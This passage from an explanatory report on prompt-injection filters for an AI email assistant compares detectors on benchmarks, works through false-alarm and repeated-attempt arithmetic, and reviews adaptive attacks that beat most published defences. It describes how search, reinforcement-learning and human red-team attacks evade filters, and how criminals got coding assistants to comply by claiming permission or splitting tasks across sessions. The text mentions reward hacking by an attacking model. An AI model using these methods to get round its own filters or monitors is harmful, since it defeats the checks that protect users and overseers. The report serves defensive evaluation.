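PIGuard had the lowest miss rate of the fifteen filters on BIPIA but missed nearly every attack on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, a filter's rank on BIPIA was practically unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo. False positives were more consistent, and a filter that blocked a lot of harmless text on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too.

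PIGuard's published training data largely explains its results. It includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks Liu tested with. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. When the instructions were inside a product record, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying one it had not. Training on an attack therefore did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs' training data included injections planted in documents and tool results. Liu searched parts of that data and found no overlap with any of the three tests.

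All of Liu's miss rates are probably too low. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, and the attacks came from fixed lists, so nobody was adapting them to the filter.

### Small filters and ordinary language

The filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters shows how this difference can matter in principle. Filters also have practical limits on input length. Several of those in Liu's comparison process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words of English, so a longer email needs more than one run, and each extra run is another chance of a false alarm.

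Size is only part of the explanation, however. Liu also tested two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Given the user's request along with the text, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent tests. Horizon-Labs, with 308 million parameters, did better on both tests. Shire and Kim tested attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming. DistilBERT, a neural network, caught 43.5% of them, while a classifier based on word counts caught 91.6%.

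Some attacks can be worded so that nothing looks wrong, as with the sentence about forwarding an invoice. One class of injections in BIPIA asks the model to do an unrelated but harmless-looking task. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on such inputs, the best filter caught 39% of these injections, and every other approach caught at most 20%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that real attackers often use no instructions. They examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and detected hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only data, such as a list of skills in white letters on a white page. Strictly speaking, this is false data rather than an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it.

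### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Words that are common in attacks also occur in ordinary mail. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words, and showed that leading filters had learned to treat words like "ignore" as near-proof of an attack. Some newer filters still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite filter blocked 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own filter blocked none, but a filter can easily achieve a low rate on this test by blocking very little. In Shire and Kim's study, two general safety filters wrongly blocked fewer security-related prompts than the specialised ones did, but they also caught fewer than half of the attacks.

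On the ordinary test, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter reached an F1 of 0.988 and wrongly blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31% of another 872 harmless prompts about security and AI, selected by topic from public collections. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because the filter gave many of these prompts scores above 0.9. No threshold in any of the five training runs kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking fewer than 10% of them, and the lowest rate averaged 23%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the results don't predict how often the filter would block ordinary mail. They are more relevant to a company whose staff write about security all day.

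False alarms can also have no visible cause. One AgentDojo tool returns a short message confirming a new password, and PIGuard gives the message the maximum score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 blocks 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results, which arrive as lists of labelled fields. A developer who tests it only on emails would underestimate how often it blocks results from the assistant's calendar or file search.

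An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to train filters on harmless text that resembles an attack. *CAPTURE* (2025) generates harmless requests containing trigger words for particular subjects, such as films and stocks, and adds them to the training data. Kale and Vishwanath retrained a probe on the assistant's own activations. They paired each attack of one type with two harmless examples, one showing the same moment of the same conversation without the injection and the other containing a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 80% of the injection-free moments and 98% of the look-alikes, while the retrained probe flagged 17% and 11%.

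The improvement carries over only partly. The retrained probe still flagged a third of harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting. In applications it had not been trained on, it caught only 58% of attacks that used no special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Shire and Kim also found that training on specially written look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections.

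### Ten attacks in 100,000 emails

Suppose the company running the email assistant handles 100,000 emails a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless mail. These figures are invented, but a filter this good would be near the top of the table above.

On an average day, the filter catches 9.5 attacks. It also blocks 1% of the 99,990 harmless emails, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Reviewing a day's alarms at one minute each would take almost 17 hours. Catching every attack would add half a true alarm a day and leave the 1,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless email in 10,000.

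The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. If 1,000 of the 100,000 emails were attacks, the same filter would produce 950 true alarms and 990 false ones. Few studies have measured base rates. The resume study's figure is 1%, but its applicants had an obvious motive. Most of that 1% only hid keywords, so fewer than 1 resume in 1,000 contained an injected instruction. F1 doesn't reflect the effect of a low base rate when half of the test set is attacks, as in Shire and Kim's main test.

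False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each text, and its errors are independent, an assistant that needs to read 20 texts has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked (1 − 0.99²⁰). In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 blocked 30% of tool results and would have stopped 69% of tasks.

Some developers use a fast filter only to decide what a slower model should check, so a false alarm delays an email rather than losing it. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the load for a million tool results, 1% of which contained attacks. At the default threshold, their standard probe sent 315,000 results to the second check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. The retrained probe sent 74,000, which would take 21 hours. A stricter threshold, set so that 1% of normal results in the training applications exceeded it, reduced the load much further, and the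 retrained probe still flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the assistant.

### Fifty attempts

A miss rate of 5% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a chance p of passing the filter and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes the filter is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chance exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance for 50 attempts falls to 39%. These are chances of passing the filter, not attack success rates.

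Attack attempts are often not independent. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so if an attacker sends one email fifty times, or to fifty users of the same assistant, the filter misses either every copy or none. Rewordings of the same attack also tend to get the same result. In an extreme case, a filter might always miss one kind of attack in twenty and always catch the others. Its average miss rate is 5%, and an attacker who knows only one kind still has a 5% chance of getting through after fifty attempts.

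The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may improve. The defender can adapt too. Munirathinam's filter includes a tracker that counts near misses from each source. In a functional test with a threshold of 0.7, ten texts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The tracker then lowered the threshold for that source, and the filter blocked an eleventh text scoring 0.63. A text with the same score from another source still passed. This makes repeated attempts harder for an attacker, if the application can reliably tell who is sending.

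### Two filters in a row

Developers often put a second filter behind the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each filter misses 5% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 pass the first filter. If the second filter's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 500, so 25 attacks (0.25%) get through both. But the attacks that pass the first filter are likely to be unusually difficult to detect. If the second filter misses half of them, 250 attacks (2.5%) get through, even though its miss rate across all attacks can still be 5%. From the two separate rates, a developer can tell only that the combined miss rate is between 0 and 5%, so she has to test the filters together.

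The second filter also adds false alarms. If either filter can block an email and each blocks 1% of harmless mail, together they block between 1% and 2% of it. If the developer instead requires both to agree before blocking, and their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but the combined miss rate rises to 9.75% because an attack gets through if either filter misses it. The false alarms are unlikely to be independent either, as a newsletter that quotes an attack may well set off both filters.

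Liu's results give some idea of how much filters' misses overlap. If any two filters each miss at least 80% of BIPIA's unrelated-task injections, at least 60% of that class must get past both. Combining filters looks more promising for other classes. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's question, while one of the judges caught 1%. For attacks involving code that does active harm, Sheltron caught 16% and the same judge caught 61%. The two evidently miss different attacks, though Liu didn't test them as a pair.

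### Other kinds of evidence

This arithmetic supports combining different kinds of signal. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably share blind spots, so a second filter should use evidence that the first doesn't have. Munirathinam proposes seven such signals, borrowed from other fields. They include a change of writing style partway through a document, decoy tools that no legitimate task would use, and a record of where each piece of data came from. Another uses a sequence-alignment method from genetics to recognise reworded versions of known attacks.

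Evidence that this works is still limited. Munirathinam tested one combination on 50 machine-written business documents, 30 of which contained attacks. The writing-style detector caught none of the attacks by itself. The detector, the alignment method and the pattern rules together caught 22, and the reported F1 implies they also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The result supports using more than one filter, but the writing-style detector made no detectable contribution. The alignment method also increased false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 out of 339.

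Akinrele and Gowda compared filters based on words, on meaning and on structural signs, such as text that imitates a system message or claims higher authority. The best filter changed from one test to the next. Adding structural signs to a strong classifier improved it slightly in some settings, including a few of the harder ones at low false-positive rates.

The assistant's own activations are another source of evidence, and using them takes little extra compute because the model already produces them. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token influences others, and reports almost no errors on injections in tool results in its developers' own tests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks by tracking how a prompt's similarity to known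 harmless prompts changes from layer to layer. On an older Llama model, this method caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. But filters that use internal signals aren't always better than filters that use text. On AgentDojo, Kale and Vishwanath's word-counting filter separated attacks from the matching injection-free moments at least as well as their probe did, although it was worse at catching attacks without special formatting.

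The resume study has perhaps the most convincing example, because its detectors use information that the extracted text lacks. One looks for tiny letters or text in the colour of the background, then uses a language model to check whether the hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation. The other compares an image of the page with the text a computer extracts from it. Both rely on the applicant having to hide the passage from a human recruiter. On hand-labelled resumes, they outperformed general-purpose filters. Similar checks would catch hidden text in an email, but an attacker doesn't need to hide anything in a message that only the assistant will read.

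Giving a filter more information helps only if the filter can use it. Sheltron has an input field for the user's goal. When Liu filled it in, the share of AgentDojo attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20% to 9%, and false positives on τ-bench at the default threshold rose from 4% to 70%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the field, so Sheltron may not have been trained for it.

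## Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most of the miss rates given so far come from static evaluations, which test a defence against a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and the results of earlier attempts. Suppose the email assistant's filter blocks the stranger's message about the invoice. A static evaluation counts this as a hit and moves on to the next attack, but a real attacker can reword the message and send it again.

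In image recognition, tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a program misidentify what it shows. Many groups published defences that did well in their own tests, and other researchers regularly broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has gone back to weaker tests. The team, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out that most papers on defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection either reuse published lists of attacks or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The published attacks worked on some earlier model, and the defence's developers may have trained on them, as PIGuard's developers did with inputs from BIPIA.

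### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With "white-box" access, an attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal state, so he can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. At the second level, he cannot see inside the model, but he can send it any input and see the numbers behind its answer, such as a filter's score of 0.62. At the lowest level, he sees only the final output, such as the assistant's reply or a notice that the filter has blocked his email.

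An attacker can have more access to some parts of an application than to others. If an email assistant uses a filter that anyone can download, the attacker can inspect all of the filter on his own computer, even if all he sees of the assistant is its replies.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against an attacker with full knowledge. They tried 100 indirect injections from InjecAgent, a test set for agents that use tools, on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. For each defence, an optimisation program added a string to the injection and adjusted that string to make the agent more likely to take the attacker's action. If the defence was a detector, the program also adjusted the string to make the detector more likely to pass the text.

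The adapted attacks succeeded in more than half of the 100 cases against every defence on each agent. By comparison, only 9% of the original injections worked on the Llama agent when it had no defence. One detector, ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier, caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

These models were small and already dated in 2025, and only the company that runs a commercial model knows this much about it. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how the defences affected harmless inputs. Their results show that a good score on a fixed list guarantees little, but they don't measure the risk to a current assistant.

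One experiment by Nasr and colleagues suggests how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. They tested MELON, which runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with an unrelated request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs lead to the same action, the user's request cannot be the reason for it, so MELON concludes that the tool results contain an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack program succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about MELON, and in 95% when the researchers gave it the details of the defence. Keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

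### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks, whether by people or programs, repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the target or a copy of it, selects the most promising, and updates the method of producing candidates based on what worked.

Access matters so much because of the scoring step. If the filter blocks two emails and the attacker learns nothing more, he can't tell which came closer to passing. If he can see that the filter scored one 0.97 and the other 0.71, he can discard the first and work on the second. Nasr and colleagues found that their search program couldn't measure progress from a bare yes or no, so they had another language model read the target's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

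They used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use full knowledge of a model to calculate which single-token replacements look most promising. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes texts, and training adjusts its parameters to favour texts that scored well. The search attack also uses a language model to propose texts, but without changing its parameters. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and prompts the model to improve on a selection of them. The fourth family is human red teaming, in which people do all four steps themselves.

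Automatic scoring can mislead the researchers as well. In an attack on StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacking model learned to repeat one string. This raised its score but gave almost no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they checked all their attacks for it by hand.

### Twelve defences tested again

The team attacked 12 published defences, using whichever methods seemed most likely to work against each. Several of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios against these two, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95%. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's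 developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained against jailbreaks. Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' papers, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Four of the 12 are filters of the kind that might stand in front of the email assistant. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search program had up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the filter's score and verdict after each one. The attack success rates below are shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The "fixed attack" column shows the result of AgentDojo's standard attack for comparison.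 The assistant's model is Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout.

| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

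The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The ProtectAI row also leaves out some attack goals because that filter misclassified the targeted secret as an attack and removed it.

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard stopped it completely and held up best against the search, but with PIGuard the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without a filter. ProtectAI's filter reduced task completion just as much, yet the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios, so blocking a lot of harmless text doesn't by itself make a filter robust. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the better results would hold if developers tuned the filters to an acceptable false-positive rate. PIGuard's near-total failure on AgentDojo at Liu's stricter threshold supports that doubt.

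The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter, so a static evaluation would have given the assistant a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, 81% with ProtectAI, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The higher figure for ProtectAI probably reflects slight differences in the goals and the large variation between runs of the search, rather than any help from the filter. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

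Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, with nothing obviously harmful and no open attempt to override the user. As with the sentence about the invoice, a filter that receives only the text could not block them without also blocking many real notices. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several guardrails in combination, though they give no separate figures for this.

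They still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and can stop "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". This fits the survey of real web pages, where most injections were copies of a few templates.

The team did not test "plan-then-execute" defences. In these designs, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add an action. The attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios, leaving little to measure. Nasr and colleagues warn that such designs suit only some tasks. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email requests, it can't plan without reading the email.

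### Five hundred people and a search program

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote text for the assistant to find while working, then watched the assistant's reasoning and tool use. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running. Participants beat every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

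Attackers can beat every challenge even when very few of their attempts succeed. In the PromptGuard challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1% when it was GPT-5 Mini. A company could truthfully report that about 99% of attacks on the GPT-5 Mini system failed, even though attackers reached their goal.

Success rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. This is probably because the two versions attracted different people, or more practised ones, rather than because the filter helped attackers. Nasr and colleagues also warn that unskilled or repetitive submissions can distort such averages.

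The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. The participants had an advantage, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario independently, while the search had only one run at it. Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. They may not have put the same effort into every scenario, so the best participant's small lead over the search doesn't mean much.

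A good automated search was therefore about as strong as a good individual attacker in 2025, and weaker than a crowd. A developer who runs only the search may miss attacks that a group of people would find. Nasr and colleagues, who published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, recommend that companies keep using human red teams and tell those teams about every defence in place.

### Learning from refusals

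An attacker who makes 800 attempts has more chances to get lucky than one who makes a single attempt, and he can also learn from his failures. The formula for repeated attempts accounts only for the extra chances. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the two advantages separately in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

They wrote 21 scenarios, such as an assistant that reviews a supplier's email or extracts tasks from the minutes of a meeting. An attacking language model controlled one part of the input and had up to 15 rounds. After each round it saw the defending model's response and could change its approach, while the defending model started afresh every time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. The contests used no filters, so the results measure the models' own resistance.

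In the first round, the attacker succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1% of those against Gemini, so a test that stopped there would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. By the fifteenth round, the attack success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

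To test whether learning made the difference, Jain and colleagues reran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker. Both had 15 attempts per contest, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them. That attacker won 13 of 36 contests. The other won none, failing in all 540 attempts. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model had approved code that the attacker may have repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a clear difference. The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, but it suggests that the formula can badly underestimate an attacker who learns from the responses.

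The averages also hide large differences between goals. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got another user's secret out of Opus 30 times and out of Gemini 3 times. Attacks that relied on forged authority in the review of a scientific paper succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus. An attacker who knows which model is in use can therefore choose a goal that is more likely to succeed against it.

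Repairs had equally uneven results. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 23 to 0 out of 90 in the two scenarios about forged authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in the scenario about the other user's secret.

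More rounds of attack don't always raise the success rate. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes jailbreak tests by the network company Cisco on 15 commercial models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time as single requests and 73% of the time when spread over a conversation, but all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single requests. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could rank the models wrongly.

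### What the one unbroken filter checked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports one filter that no adaptive attack got past. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The target chatbot's instructions contained three secrets: a login token, a database identifier and a code for escalating complaints. The attacker, another language model, tried to extract them by messaging the chatbot directly. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, and carried its best attempts forward.

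They compared nine configurations, from no defence to all the defences combined. The first defence to fail was an input filter that combined pattern rules with a language model as judge. The attacker extracted all three secrets in round 39. Written security rules in the chatbot's instructions lasted until round 49, markers around the user's text until round 84, and a stated order of priority among instructions until round 247. The last to fail, in round 277, was a "sandwich" that placed the security rules both before and after the other instructions. In a test of only 25 rounds, 0.4% of the attacks on the sandwich had leaked anything, at worst a fragment of the instructions.

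The output filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds, either alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues ran each test three times and report 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. They conclude that ordinary program code, not the model under attack, should enforce security boundaries.

The filter blocked any response that repeated part of the chatbot's instructions word for word. The researchers looked for leaks in nearly the same way. They counted a leak if a response contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's assigned name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter therefore blocked almost every response that would have counted as a leak. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or described it in other words, the filter would have let the response through and the researchers would have recorded no leak.

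Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both their filter and their scoring miss paraphrased and encoded text, and they propose a further check for it as future work. The result of zero shows that the filter did what its code specifies, whatever the attacker tried. This has some value, because no wording can change how a string comparison works. The filter is complete relative to the rule "no response contains these exact strings", in the same way as the check on the assistant's list of addresses. The experiment does not show whether the secrets leaked in another form.

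The same paper also reports a test of all the defences combined except the output filter. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.3. No secret leaked word for word in 500 rounds, although most of the same defences had leaked all three when used alone. This was a single run, and the same gap in the scoring applies. Still, the result supports combining defences more strongly than the conclusion about model-based defences would suggest.

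For the email assistant, a filter of this kind would suit passwords and access tokens, because they rarely belong in an outgoing email and a thief usually needs every character. It would do much less to protect the private document in the stranger's request. The user sends documents to people every day, so the filter can't simply block their contents, and a summary may be enough for a thief. Deep and colleagues did not measure how often their filter blocked harmless responses. They recommend keeping secrets out of a model's instructions wherever possible, so that no filter is needed to protect them.

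### Real attackers and their means

Few real attackers have the conditions that Nasr and colleagues gave their search program. Someone who writes to a stranger's email assistant doesn't see the filter's score. He may never learn whether the filter blocked his message or the model ignored it, and the company may bar his address after a few tries. A developer could reasonably say that a 90% success rate in the laboratory doesn't mean attacks will succeed 90% of the time against her product.

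Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so a defence isn't considered secure if it only stops attackers who lack these. This is the right standard for a claim of completeness. But the effort matters to a developer deciding whether a filter is worth its cost, and the evidence on it is mixed.

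Not seeing the filter's score does little to stop an attacker. The competition's participants had no scores either, although they could watch the assistant work, which an outsider usually can't. Attackers can also download ProtectAI's filter, PromptGuard or PIGuard and get as many scores as they like on their own computers. The number of attempts needed isn't much of an obstacle. When the search succeeded, the median scenario with a filter took between 21 and 46 attempts, and the search rarely gained much after 200.

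Limits on the number of tries are more promising. The median without a filter was 13 attempts, so the filters made the attacker need roughly two to four times as many. This gives the company more failed attempts to notice, as David C recommends. Jain and colleagues also found that the attack success rate within 15 rounds was 57% against defending models that kept no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against models that retained it. An assistant that processes each email with no record of earlier ones lacks this advantage.

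An attacker can avoid the limits by practising on a copy, but the attack must then also work on the real system. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs succeeded again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker is therefore at a disadvantage at least until he learns which model the email assistant uses.

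There is little direct evidence of what criminals do. The best recent source is *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a report for Cisco's security research group Talos. Biasini and his colleagues collected records of the prompts that criminals had typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The criminals had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

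The researchers found that criminals usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* adds that some criminals split a project into pieces that each looked harmless. In one case, when a model refused, the criminal switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

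These records concern people who misuse a model themselves, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, so they can't be used to estimate how often injections get past filters. The stranger can't change models as the criminal did, because the user's company chooses the model that reads her mail. The sample also overrepresents careless criminals, because careful ones don't leave their records on the open internet.

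With those limits, the records support both sides of the argument. Real attackers used far simpler methods than the ones in the laboratory, which suggests that a filter for crude attacks would stop many of them. But these attackers had no reason to try harder while crude methods worked. If filters stop the crude attempts, some attackers will give up and others will adapt, and the records don't show how many would do each.

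### A detector that withstood its developers' attack

Not every detector has failed under adaptive attack. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built PIShield, a filter that passes incoming text through a language model and applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the last token. They trained it on 20,000 texts, half of which had an instruction inserted. In their tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of attacks on average and blocked 0.5% of harmless texts.

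Zou and colleagues then attacked PIShield with full knowledge of both the classifier and the models. An optimisation program adjusted each injection to fool the detector and control the assistant at the same time. PIShield missed 2% of these attacks on one test set and none on three others, with 100 texts in each. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because a model has to process an injection as an instruction in order to obey it, and PIShield checks for traces of that processing.

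This is a better reason for optimism than a low miss rate on a fixed list. It is most convincing when the detector reads the activations of the same model that runs the assistant. If that model is closed, the developer has to use a smaller open model for detection, and text that the large model treats as an instruction might not leave the same trace in the small one. This approach also doesn't protect against false data that contains no instruction.

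The test was fairly light. Zou and colleagues used one gradient-based method for 100 steps per text, and Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend the other three families. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, is also a discouraging precedent. It prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers trained it with adaptive attackers in mind and reported almost no misses, even against their own adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. Nobody outside PIShield's team seems to have published a similar attempt on PIShield, so its resistance to a determined attacker is still uncertain.

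Even if PIShield holds up, it may not suit an inbox. It looks for instructions in text that should contain only data, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may block text that legitimately includes instructions. They measured the 0.5% on harmless texts such as encyclopaedia passages and stories, but the user's mail contains many legitimate requests, which are often the messages she most wants the assistant to read.

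## Attack surface: what it is and how it is measured

A system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can send data into it, get data out of it or cause it to act. An attack on the email assistant needs a way in and a way to do harm. Detectors such as PIShield leave both in place and check what comes through. A developer can also remove some of these ways, which protects the user even against attacks that no detector would recognise.

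*Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) advises installing only the product features people need, because this reduces the amount of code open to attack. Unlike fixing known bugs, this also helps with bugs nobody has found yet, since an attacker can't exploit a feature that isn't installed.

### Surface, vulnerability, path and damage

A vulnerability is an error or weakness in a system's design, implementation or operation. Howard, Pincus and Wing use this definition in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003) and also express it formally. If Beh(S) is the set of all sequences of states and actions that a system S can go through, then

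Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

contains everything the real system can do that its designers did not intend. Their example is a program that should process inputs of up to 512 characters and reject longer ones. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer input that contains code, and the program runs the code.

The attack surface doesn't depend on whether the code has flaws. A network connection that accepts data from strangers is part of the surface even if the code behind it is perfect. A flaw in a program that is switched off is still a vulnerability, but it is outside the surface. An attack path is one route an attacker could take through the system, such as from a stranger's email through a file search tool to an outgoing message.

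*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) defines a threat model as a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what the system assumes it can trust. The requests that a user types are part of the attack surface if the threat model includes a dishonest employee who uses the assistant, but not if it includes only strangers. The attack surface does not measure potential damage. An assistant has the same openings whether its user is a trainee with an empty folder or the finance director, but a breach of the director's account would do far more damage.

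The formal definition of a vulnerability fits a length-check bug better than it fits prompt injection, because an attacker's theft can consist of the same actions the assistant's user requests every day. To count the theft as unintended, the designers would have to record in each state whose request led to the action, and the model keeps no reliable record of that.

### Counting the openings in Windows

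Howard and his two co-authors wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was more secure than the last. They counted opportunities for attack rather than bugs, because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. They described these opportunities along three dimensions. "Targets and enablers" are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or can use to gain that control. "Channels and protocols" are the connections through which the attacker reaches them and the rules for communicating over those connections. "Access rights" determine who may do what with each program or piece of data.

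For Windows, they listed 20 kinds of opening, including network sockets on which a program listens, guest accounts, files that anyone may change, and applications that run scripts. Each instance has a weight, and the total is the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ). An open socket adds 1.0. A service, which is a program running in the background, adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. An administrator can therefore reduce a service's contribution from 2.1 to 0.4 by running it under an ordinary account and starting it only when needed.

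Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server had a relative attack surface quotient (RASQ) of 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after Howard and colleagues applied a security checklist. For Windows 2000, the checklist reduced the RASQ from 342.2 to 305.1. Systems configured according to the checklist had escaped the Code Red worm. Windows 2000 came with the web server switched on, and many owners of infected computers, including one of the three researchers, did not know it was running.

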